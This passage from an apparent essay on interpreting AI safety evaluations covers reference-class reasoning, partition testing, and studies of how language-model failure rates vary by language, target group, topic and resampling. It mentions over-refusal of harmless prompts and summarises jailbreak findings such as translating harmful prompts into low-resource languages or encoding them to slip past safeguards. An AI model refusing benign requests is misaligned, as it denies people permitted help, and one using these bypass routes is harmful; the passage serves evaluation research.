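Pollock has found that many people resist this inference but readily assume that two properties are statistically independent when they see no connection between them. He points out that the two assumptions are equivalent. Suppose 2% of prompts fail and 5% are in Hindi. Someone who multiplies these figures to predict that 0.1% of all prompts are Hindi prompts that fail has assumed that 2% of the Hindi prompts fail. If the Hindi prompts are the subgroup in the invented test set, the correct figure is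 1.5% rather than 0.1%.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, reaches a similar default using only finite sets. The average rate across all subsets of a given size equals the rate in the whole set. He imagines a company of 100 soldiers with a command unit of 10. Of the 100 soldiers, 25 are non-commissioned officers (NCOs), such as sergeants. Across all groups of 10 soldiers, the average number of NCOs is 2.5, though about 4.8% of the groups have none and 18.1% have one. With no other information about the command unit, Thorn would expect 25% of its members to be NCOs.

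A part's actual failure rate can be higher than its expected rate. In the invented test set, 2% is right on average but wrong for both the subgroup and the rest. That estimate might be good enough for someone making many small decisions, where the errors can average out, but not for a clinic making a single decision that depends on whether Korean prompts fail less than 5% of the time.

### Subsets chosen by meaning

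Most people would look for NCOs in a command unit first, but Thorn calculates as if the unit were any other group of 10 soldiers.

Readers of evaluation reports don't choose subsets at random. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, and nearly all of them could only be described by listing their members. The few that interest readers have names, such as "the Hindi prompts" or "the prompts about self-harm". Nearly all subsets resemble the whole test set, but that doesn't show that these few do.

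A random selection of 50 prompts from the invented test set would include 15 or more of the 20 failures less than once in 10¹⁶ draws. An evaluator who found 15 failures among 50 Hindi prompts would therefore conclude that the language, or something associated with it, affects the failure rate.

Thorn states that direct inference assumes the case in question is as likely to have the property as a random member of the reference class, the set that supplies the frequency. He describes it as an open problem to say exactly when this assumption is reasonable.

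For a subset of prompts, it helps to ask whether the feature that defines it could affect the response. If evaluators number their prompts in random order and don't send the numbers to the model, the prompts whose numbers end in 7 should fail about as often as the rest. The same goes for a random 1,000 responses that an evaluator sends to a second grader, as long as both graders apply the same standard. But the model does receive a prompt's language and topic, so these could affect the response. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about how language models behave, which counting subsets can't provide.

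### When narrower information takes over

Every prompt belongs to many sets whose failure rates may differ, so it can be unclear which rate to apply. This is the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In his example, which Williamson (2022) quotes in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, the relevant class for a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, not 21-year-olds in general.

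Pollock's version for sets is called subproperty defeat. Suppose that 2% of all prompts fail, that 40% of prompts about illegal substances fail, and that nobody has a figure for Hindi prompts about illegal substances. Either rate could serve as a guess for them, but the 40% takes precedence because it comes from the narrower set.

More specific rates also improve forecasts. Thorn proves that, among policies that treat indistinguishable cases alike, using the most specific rates available gives the most accurate probabilities under every "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts. Average squared error is a proper scoring rule. In the invented test set, forecasting a 2% chance of failure for every prompt gives an average squared error of 0.0196. Forecasting 30% for the subgroup and 0.53% for the rest gives 0.0155, about 21% less.

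A reader may not need to know a part's rate to stop applying the overall rate to it. Good reason to believe that the two rates differ is enough, according to Reichenbach's rule as Thorn formulates it in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. For example, if all 16 policy areas made up equal shares of the test set, Fable 5.1's decline on illegal substances would imply a failure rate above 13% in that area, so a reader shouldn't apply the overall 5.33% to it.

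Taken literally, though, this rule would block almost every inference. A part with 50 prompts can have a failure rate of 0% or 2% but not 0.47%, so its rate is certain to differ from an overall rate of 0.47%. Thorn discusses the extreme case, a class with one member, where the rate must be 0% or 100%. Henry Kyburg's solution was to compare ranges. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all you know about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%. That range includes 25% and is less precise, so Kyburg would let you keep using 25%. By the same rule, if you know only that the Hindi failure rate on claude.ai is at most 3.3%, the limit if each language has an equal share of the prompts, you have no reason to abandon 0.47% as a guess. Thorn thinks Kyburg's rule permits some inferences it shouldn't.

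The less a developer publishes about the parts of a test set, the harder it is to overturn the default assumption that the overall rate applies to each part. A reader may have no specific objection to that assumption only because nobody has released the results that would support one.

Williamson shows that Reichenbach's rule can also produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and 97% of those with tuberculosis do. If you know only that someone is 21, the rule gives a 17% chance of a cough. It gives 97% if he has tuberculosis, and 17% again if he doesn't and you have no separate figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis. But the first figure has to be a weighted average of the other two, which is impossible unless he has no chance of having tuberculosis. Williamson concludes that standard Bayesian approaches can't adopt the rule, and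 he defends a non-standard one. Readers of evaluations can run into the same inconsistency. If the overall failure rate is 2% and one language's rate is 30%, they can't keep assuming 2% for all the other languages, because those must average less than 2%.

Reichenbach's rule doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the overall failure rate is 2%, Hindi prompts fail 6% of the time and drug prompts 10%. What should the drug counsellor in Delhi expect for Hindi prompts about drugs? Reichenbach would have drawn no conclusion. Thorn suggests that in such cases it is reasonable to expect a figure between the two rates. Pollock disagrees, and compares the situation to a patient who tests positive for a rare disease on two unrelated tests. Intuitively, two positive results make the disease more likely than either does alone. His formula for combining the rates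 amounts to multiplying the odds:

rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

Here r and s are the rates in the two classes and a is the overall rate. If r is 6%, s is 10% and a is 2%, the result is about 26%. Someone with no results for the combination could use either answer as a default, yet one is at least two and a half times the other.

All these rules also need some limit on what counts as a class. Thorn gives the example of predicting whether a dachshund named Flint will live to be 12. Flint belongs to the class made up of himself and every dachshund that died before 12. This class is very narrow, and almost none of its members reached 12, but nobody should use it to predict Flint's lifespan. Pollock excludes such classes by requiring that properties be "projectible", meaning suitable for generalizing from, but he concedes that nobody has a good analysis of projectibility.

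### What would have to be true

In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, Salmon calls a set homogeneous with respect to an attribute if no properties divide it into parts where the attribute has a different probability than in the whole. The set must have no such division at all, including any that nobody has found or that would be impractical to make.

Few sets could meet this standard if any property could define a part. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, reports Coffa's view that the only homogeneous reference classes are trivial ones, where every member has the attribute or none does. This is clearly true of a graded test set if "the prompts that failed" counts as a part.

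A more modest assumption is that the relevant subgroups, such as languages, topics and groups of users, all have the same failure rate as the whole test set. The obvious way to check this is to calculate the rate in each subgroup, but an evaluator who has done that no longer needs the overall rate as a guide. The assumption is most useful when it rests on other evidence, such as a series of earlier models that did equally well in two languages.

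A part can also match a whole that isn't homogeneous. Shalizi, in *The Bactra Review*, explains Salmon's idea by sorting cases into cells whose cases all have the same probability of the outcome. If a part draws its cases from the cells in the same proportions as the whole, it has the same expected rate. Suppose 90% of the prompts in every language are routine, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 20%. Each language then has a failure rate of 2.9%, the same as the test set. A user who sends only hard prompts, in any language, would see a failure rate of 20%.

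Even a property that has probability 1 in the whole may not have it in a part. Pollock's example is the real numbers, which include the rational numbers (fractions such as 3/4) and the irrational ones (such as √2). Irrational numbers are so much more numerous that the probability of a real number being irrational is plausibly 1, yet among the rational numbers it is 0. This can happen because the rationals, although infinite in number, make up a zero share of the real numbers.

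In a finite test set, any failure lowers the pass rate, so a pass rate of exactly 100% holds in every part. But there is no practical limit to the prompts people could send. Across those prompts, a model's probability of failure could be zero, or too close to zero for any test to detect, and the model could still fail every time someone includes a particular string of characters. A failure probability of zero is therefore a weaker claim than the absence of any failures, and only the stronger claim can safely be applied to every part.

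### How software testers justify one test per class

Ordinary software can also receive far more inputs than anyone could test. In partition testing, testers divide the inputs into classes and try one or a few from each. They rely on the assumption that if the program gives a correct result for one value in a class, it does so for all of them. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) call this the uniformity hypothesis in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*. They admit that the hypothesis is strong and may seem unreasonable, but say it makes explicit what testers often assume.

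They also describe a trade-off in which the more a tester assumes, the fewer tests she needs. The strongest assumption, that the program is correct, requires no tests. Likewise, someone who assumes that all languages have the same failure rate needs no Hindi prompts to estimate the rate in Hindi.

With ordinary code, a tester can often see why the hypothesis should hold. Suppose a program charges half price for children under 12 and full price for everyone else. The code compares the customer's age with 12, selects one of two prices, and never uses the age again. A tester who reads it can see that a five-year-old and a nine-year-old must get the same price, so one test covers both.

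Classes can also come from the specification, which describes what the program is supposed to do. Bernot and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in order. In its specification, the result depends on whether the first number is no larger than the second and whether the rest of the list is in order, which gives four cases. A tester who treated all numbers alike might try the lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6). In both, the first number is larger than the second and the rest is in order, so three of the four cases would go untested.

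Classes based on a specification can still hide a fault. Bernot and colleagues construct a program that stores items in a stack and is supposed to report the top one. If exactly one item has been added since the last removal, the program reports the height of the stack instead. A natural set of tests based on the specification misses this fault, but Bernot and colleagues note that tests based on the code would find it.

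Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, introduced the term "revealing" for the kind of class that testers want. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain that in such a class either every input succeeds or every input fails. They call these classes homogeneous, but their requirement is stricter than Salmon's and allows only the cases that Coffa considered trivial.

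Hamlet and Taylor doubt that testers can rely on such classes. They consider a partition that groups inputs only if they have the same correct output and the program gives them all the same output. One test per class would then be conclusive. But to use this partition, the tester has to know that the program's output never differs from the correct one, and showing that amounts to proving the program correct. If the classes are imperfect, a class may contain an undiscovered failure even though its test succeeded.

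Their calculations show that a few successes prove little without the uniformity hypothesis. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests on randomly chosen typical inputs. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. In their variations on an earlier simulation, dividing the inputs into classes found failures only slightly better than random testing. The advantage was clearer when some classes had much higher failure rates than the rest and testers tested those classes more heavily.

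### Why a trained network is different

The ticket program has a line of code that separates children from adults, but a language model has no line that makes it refuse requests about drugs. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a set order, whatever the prompt is about, and its behavior depends on billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some models send different words through different groups of weights, but training determines that routing too.

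If a tester grouped prompts by the lines of code that process them, Hindi and English prompts would fall into the same class, along with harmless and dangerous ones, and that class would contain both passes and failures. Researchers can look for patterns in a network's internal activity, but then have to test whether those patterns predict failures. They can't divide the inputs just by reading the code, as a programmer can with the ticket program.

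A usage policy can serve as a partial specification that divides requests into classes, as Anthropic's does with its 16 policy areas. Each area groups requests that people consider similar, but the network may process them differently.

Researchers have still tried to adapt partition testing to machine learning. *TopoMap* (2025) observes that existing techniques often rely on a program's execution or specification, and that none had been applied directly to deep-learning software. It instead maps inputs by their features, without using the model. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) assumes a version of the uniformity hypothesis for machine-learned systems, in which inputs with the same combination of features should produce the same behavior.

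In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) start with classes of inputs that experts believe are equivalent, and keep a class only while its test results agree. When a new result disagrees, the tester may have to split the class in two. They demonstrate the method on software for self-driving vehicles. Applied to Anthropic's single-turn test on the API, it would immediately reject "all harmful requests" as a class, because some passed and some failed. It would have no grounds to reject a class of Swahili requests, because the test included none.

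Safety evaluators also extend results from small inputs to large ones. In software testing, Bernot and colleagues call this a regularity hypothesis, the assumption that a program that is correct on every input up to a certain size is also correct on larger ones. Someone who trusts a model in long conversations because it did well on single messages makes a similar assumption. Fable 5.1's child-safety results are a reason for caution, because they were far worse over several turns than on single messages.

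## How uneven language models are across topics, languages and groups

Researchers have compared language models' failure rates by target group, topic and language, and have often found large differences. The gap between languages has nearly closed in some recent models, and some measured gaps come partly from translation or grading.

### Who the request targets

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) asked in *Safety Is Not Universal* whether models protect some groups of people better than others. They built a test set of 43,961 jailbreak prompts, each designed to make a model write hateful content about one of 16 groups. The English part covers 13 groups and the Portuguese part nine, with about 2,000 prompts per group. An AI model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement about the group with a scenario (such as mythology or economics) and one of four jailbreak strategies.

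The researchers sent every prompt to 14 models: 12 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three AI graders graded each response, and their majority verdict matched human annotators' labels on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 responses.

The table covers the groups that appear in both languages. It shows how many percentage points the share of attacks that models resisted was above or below the average.

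| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jewish people | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Native peoples | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| People with disabilities | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The largest gap within a single model was 42%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model resisted 16% of attacks overall, but 31% of those on Black people and only 7% to 8% of those on people with mental or physical disabilities. With about 2,000 prompts per group, chance could shift a group's rate by at most about 2.5 points either way.

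Brito and colleagues argue that larger models protect groups less evenly. In the Qwen family, the standard deviation across groups in the share of attacks resisted grew from 0.4 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 6.2 points in the 32-billion one. This is partly because the smaller model resisted only 2% of attacks, so its rates couldn't differ much between groups. But the standard deviation also doubled relative to the average. Factors other than size matter too, since a Llama model with one billion parameters resisted 36% of attacks with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

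The paper describes the attacks on different groups as identical, but each group's prompts started from different hateful statements, and some groups may have received subtler ones. The test also had no harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request mentioning Black people would look very safe. The jailbreak strategy affected how often models resisted even more than the target group did. In English, models resisted about 39% of attacks that disguised the request, for example by encoding it, but only 7% of those that presented it as an exercise in logic.

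### Ten topics and twenty models

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, compared topics. In May and June 2025, he sent 20 commercial models 25 prompts on each of ten topics, then dropped 24 prompts that the AI grader had judged inconsistently. The average score was 73.2% safe, but scores for one model on one topic ranged from 100% down to 8.7%. Here are six of the ten topics:

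| Topic | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Cohere's Command R had the worst overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation. The test statistics that Contreras reports imply that topic accounts for about 64% of the variation in scores and model for about 15%.

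With so few prompts per topic, individual scores are imprecise. Haiku's 45.5% is 10 safe responses out of 22, which gives a 95% interval from 27% to 65%. The scores also depend on which content the policies forbid. One policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, and Contreras acknowledges that developers may regard some of this content as creative or satirical. His company wrote the policies and built the tool that generated the prompts and did the grading, though a human rater agreed with the grader on 93% of a sample.

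Fable 5.1 had a much narrower range on Anthropic's separate single-topic tests, from 95.69% to 99.90%, although the prompts and rules were different.

### Languages

Early studies found very large gaps between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts two of them. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Translation raised the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages. Their test set, MultiJail, has 315 prompts in each of ten languages, and researchers still use it.

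Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, ran MultiJail on 13 newer models. The overall failure rate was 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap varied by model:

| Model | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
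| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

The paper states that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is larger. The average gap of 2.3 points is a poor guide for someone using Mistral Large 3 or Llama 3.1.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating a prompt alone now rarely gets a harmful answer. Within each model, differences in the rate of harmful answers between English and four low-resource languages weren't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the rates were equal.

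Some language models fail safety tests more often in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 models from five companies on MultiJail, using 61 configurations with different sampling settings, which control how random the output is. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English. Sixteen of those 22 were configurations of Grok, which failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

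Whether a model is safer in Korean than in English can depend on how a request is worded. In their main study, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks about national security and public safety. When the prompts used jailbreak tactics, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English on tasks without local references. When the researchers removed the tactics and asked directly, closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five open models complied more, by 6.0 points. Models also refused harmless prompts up to twice as often in Korean, so the clinic in Seoul might get fewer harmful answers but fewer useful ones too.

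*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences in two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. AI safety institutes and other public bodies jointly tested the models in ten languages, using human annotators. Safeguards in other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, were slightly weaker than in English but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results.

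Models also have trouble with particular combinations of language and prompt. After allowing for each language's overall effect, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the prompts they analyzed were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The figure was 34% for Swahili and 17% to 27% for the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical topics such as theft and weapons.

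Results in other languages can still help predict which prompts will cause failures. When Zhang and colleagues predicted one language's results from the others, they scored 0.875 at ranking responses from safest to riskiest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a good ranking doesn't show how often the model fails.

Different prompts can also fail in different languages. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), verdicts on the same prompt agreed across 12 Indic languages only 12.8% of the time. If that means agreement in all 12, it is hard to achieve. A model that responded safely 84% of the time in each language, with failures independent across languages, would respond safely in all 12 about 12% of the time.

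### Gaps caused by translation and grading

MultiJail's translations contain serious errors. Zhang and colleagues found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one language. A model could give a harmless answer to the mistranslated question and still fail if the grader judged it against the original. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps, so bad translations explain some extreme cases but not the overall pattern.

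A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini was much more vulnerable in Yoruba than in English (0.41 compared with 0.18). Aya 101 appeared much safer in Yoruba, but its comprehension score was only 0.28. Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained Grok's better results outside English, and found that it affected only 2.2% of responses, too few to account for the gap.

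Graders may also be less reliable in some languages. Lee and colleagues measured how well AI graders agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As a grader, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on their Korean translations. When people graded 97 tasks, all five models checked still showed less harm in Korean than in English, so grading errors probably didn't create that gap.

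The choice of grader can also change the size of a gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports MultiJail failure rates for Llama 3.1 of 4.3% in low-resource languages and 1.4% in high-resource ones, a gap of about three points. Lee and colleagues found a far larger gap of 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. If both papers tested the same version, most of the difference must come from grading and other test conditions. *How I Aligned Your Model* warns that its values can't be compared with published ones because of its choice of grader. For the same reason, the change from 79% in 2023 to an average gap of 2.3 points in 2026 can't be read as a measure of progress.

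*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found no unsafe responses when Llama 3.1 8B answered 75 English prompts. The model gave 35 unsafe responses out of 375 (9.3%) when the same prompts were translated into five other languages. The 95% upper confidence bound on the English rate is 3.9%, but the measured rate in Swahili and Bengali was 10.7%. The English result therefore didn't predict the results in the other languages, though the data don't show how much of the difference came from translation, the automated grader or the model's training.

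The answer format can change a score. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of five models on questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The models scored 83% when they chose from a list of answers and 99.2% when they wrote their own answers to the same questions. Scores on two sets of factual questions didn't rise with the same change, so lenient grading is an unlikely explanation. If one subgroup of a test set had multiple-choice questions and another had open ones, the format alone could make a model look less safe on the multiple-choice subgroup.

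### Benchmarks that measure several things

The prompts in a safety benchmark may not all measure safety. Researchers can investigate this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones.

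*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, extends this to several abilities at once. Ai2 applied it to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety, so a low score may mean that a model misunderstood the questions.

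Prompts also differed within benchmarks. HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, includes requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, and results on these were much less closely related to safety than results on its other prompts. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. Performance on those was more closely related to reasoning.

Ai2 also measured how much a benchmark average leaves out about individual questions. Predictions based on a model's average score were right for 70% of questions, compared with 79% for predictions based on the model's abilities and each question's demands. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier.

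*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete data, a single trait explained only 47% of the variation in ability. Three traits explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. The average of these two scores could therefore stay the same while a model began refusing more requests of both kinds.

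Zhang and colleagues found that one trait was enough to describe models' results on MultiJail, where models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two analyses, because MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful requests, while those analyses also cover harmless requests and factual questions. On a second multilingual test set, the evidence for a single trait was borderline.

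Topics that depend on a single trait can still have different failure rates. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and every prompt has a = 1. The model fails on 1.8% of prompts with a difficulty of −2 and 27% of prompts with a difficulty of 1. If one topic has only the easier prompts and another only the harder ones, the model fails 15 times as often on the second.

### Earlier findings in machine learning

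Researchers found hidden differences between subgroups well before they tested chatbots. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups to compare, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied groups in medical imaging that the labels didn't distinguish, a problem they called hidden stratification. Their paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They looked for these subsets by adding more detailed labels, studying the errors and using an algorithm to group the cases.

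According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), breaking down a medical model's errors by the categories in patients' records can miss problems, because the errors don't always match those categories. A breakdown of language model failures by language and topic could likewise miss a dialect or a way of phrasing questions that causes errors.

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that language models made errors at every level of difficulty, as judged by people. A user therefore can't assume that a model will be reliable on questions that seem easy.

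### Why the parts differ

One likely reason for gaps between languages is that developers do most safety training in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how strongly harmful prompts produced the internal activity associated with refusal. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the prompts produced less than 10% of the English signal in most combinations of language and model. The paper suggests that models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. The weak signal suggests, but doesn't prove, that missing safety training caused the failures to refuse.

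Retraining experiments are a more direct test. *How I Aligned Your Model* trained models on safety examples in many languages. For Llama 3.1, the average MultiJail failure rate outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. In a test covering 43 training languages and 16 others, safety also improved in the 16 others.

Later training can also make a model less safe. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on ordinary instructions in a single language raised their failure rates. A company that adapts a model to Korean therefore can't assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

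Brito and colleagues ran a similar experiment with target groups. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse hateful requests, leaving out all prompts about Native Americans. The share of attacks on Native Americans that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%, which they interpret as evidence that it had learned a general concept of harm. But they didn't test harmless prompts, so it may just have learned to refuse more often.

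Models may also react to surface cues, such as words or a writing system, more than to what a request would achieve. Researchers test this by changing the wording and keeping the request the same, as Lee and colleagues did when they removed the jailbreak tactics. They also describe a case in which Mistral Large 3 avoided the names of Korean criminal organizations in Korean script but not in the Latin alphabet, though they offer it as an illustration, not proof of a cause. Medical models can take similar shortcuts. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs could learn to recognize the chest drains used to treat them, and then miss the condition in untreated patients.

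Finally, training may leave a model's behavior on some subgroups to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe underspecification, in which many possible models do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. The satellite-image models that Li and colleagues compared fit this description. They were about equally accurate on older images, but their accuracy differed on images from Africa.

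A developer could test for underspecification in language model safety by training several copies of one model, changing only the random starting values, and comparing their failure rates by subgroup. Comparing different companies' models can't replace this experiment, because those models also differ in their data and training methods. If failures move between subgroups from one training run to the next, a developer would need to measure subgroup failure rates again for every new version, even when the overall rate hasn't changed.

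## What a test-set result says about a single prompt

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each one at random from the likely options. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, but its answers can still vary because of small rounding differences in the hardware. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts five times to small open models at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

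So each prompt has its own failure rate, and a test that sends the prompt once shows only whether one response failed.

### Two quantifiers in one claim

When evaluators send each prompt several times, a claim about the results can quantify over prompts, over responses, or over both. These three claims are easy to confuse:

- **Per-prompt claim:** for every prompt, at most 1% of its responses fail.
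- **Overall claim:** at most 1% of all responses fail.
- **Ever-fail claim:** at most 1% of the prompts ever fail.

If every prompt gets the same number of responses, the overall failure rate is the average of the prompts' own rates. So if no prompt has a rate above 1%, the overall rate can't be above 1% either. But an overall rate of 1% doesn't mean that every prompt's rate is 1% or lower. Suppose evaluators send 100 prompts 100 times each, and one prompt fails every time while the rest never do. Then 100 of the 10,000 responses fail, which is an overall rate of 1%.

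The ever-fail claim also implies the overall claim if every prompt gets the same number of responses, because 1% of the prompts then produce only 1% of the responses. The per-prompt claim implies the overall claim even when the numbers differ.

If every prompt fails at most 1% of the time, the failure rate for any subset, such as the Hindi prompts, is also at most 1%. This per-prompt limit still allows occasional failures. With one response per prompt, a 1% limit on the observed failure rate of every subset would allow none, because a single failed prompt is a subset with a 100% failure rate. The per-prompt limit is hard to verify, though, since showing with 95% confidence that just one prompt meets it takes 299 responses without a failure.

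### Two models with the same overall rate

An overall rate of 1% is compatible with very different models:

| | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% of prompts always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that a random prompt fails at least once in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that a prompt fails after passing once | 1% | 0% |
| Chance that a prompt fails after failing once | 1% | 100% |

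If every prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, a user who sends the same harmful request 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. If instead 1% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, resending a refused request doesn't help. Concentrated failures are also easier for a developer to find, since one run through the test set reveals every tested prompt that fails.

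A single run through 1,000 prompts would produce about 10 failures whether a model always fails on the same 10 prompts or has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. A second run would show whether the failures are concentrated or evenly spread. The same 10 prompts would fail again if they are concentrated, while a different set of about 10 would fail if they are evenly spread, with an average of only 0.1 prompts failing both times.

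Running each prompt twice still leaves much of the distribution of per-prompt failure rates unknown. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n responses per prompt reveal only the first n "moments" of that distribution: the average of the rates, the average of their squares, and so on up to the nth power. The share of prompts that would fail at least once in 100 tries depends on the first 100 moments, so three responses per prompt can't determine it in general, even with unlimited prompts. With one response per prompt and an overall failure rate of 1%, that share could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and the two models in the table are at those extremes.

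### How many prompts can have a high rate

The overall rate does limit how many prompts can fail often. Let r be the overall rate, and let s be the share of prompts whose own rate is at least t. Those prompts alone contribute at least s × t to the average, so s × t can't exceed r, and

s ≤ r/t

This is Markov's inequality. It follows from rearranging the r/w limit on a subgroup's failure rate, with the worst prompts as the subgroup. The table applies it to Fable 5.1's results in Anthropic's single-turn test, treating the published rates as averages of the prompts' true rates.

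| Per-prompt failure rate | Largest possible share of prompts, claude.ai (0.47% overall) | Largest possible share of prompts, API (5.33% overall) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47% | 5.33% |
| At least 50% | 0.94% | 10.7% |
| At least 10% | 4.7% | 53.3% |
| At least 1% | 47% | 100% |

The claude.ai column is reassuring for someone who picks a tested prompt at random, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the tested prompts can fail half the time. It is less useful to someone with a particular prompt in mind, because that prompt may be one of the few.

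In Anthropic's coding-agent test, which ran 61 requests 10 times each, Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, failing to refuse in 59 of 610 responses. At most 5 requests could therefore have failed all 10 times, and at most 11 could have failed at least half the time.

### Sending the same prompts again

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compares a shallow test with a deep one. The study used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark whose risk categories are drawn from regulations and company policies. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. The shallow test used three responses per prompt at temperature 0. The deep test used 100 responses at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

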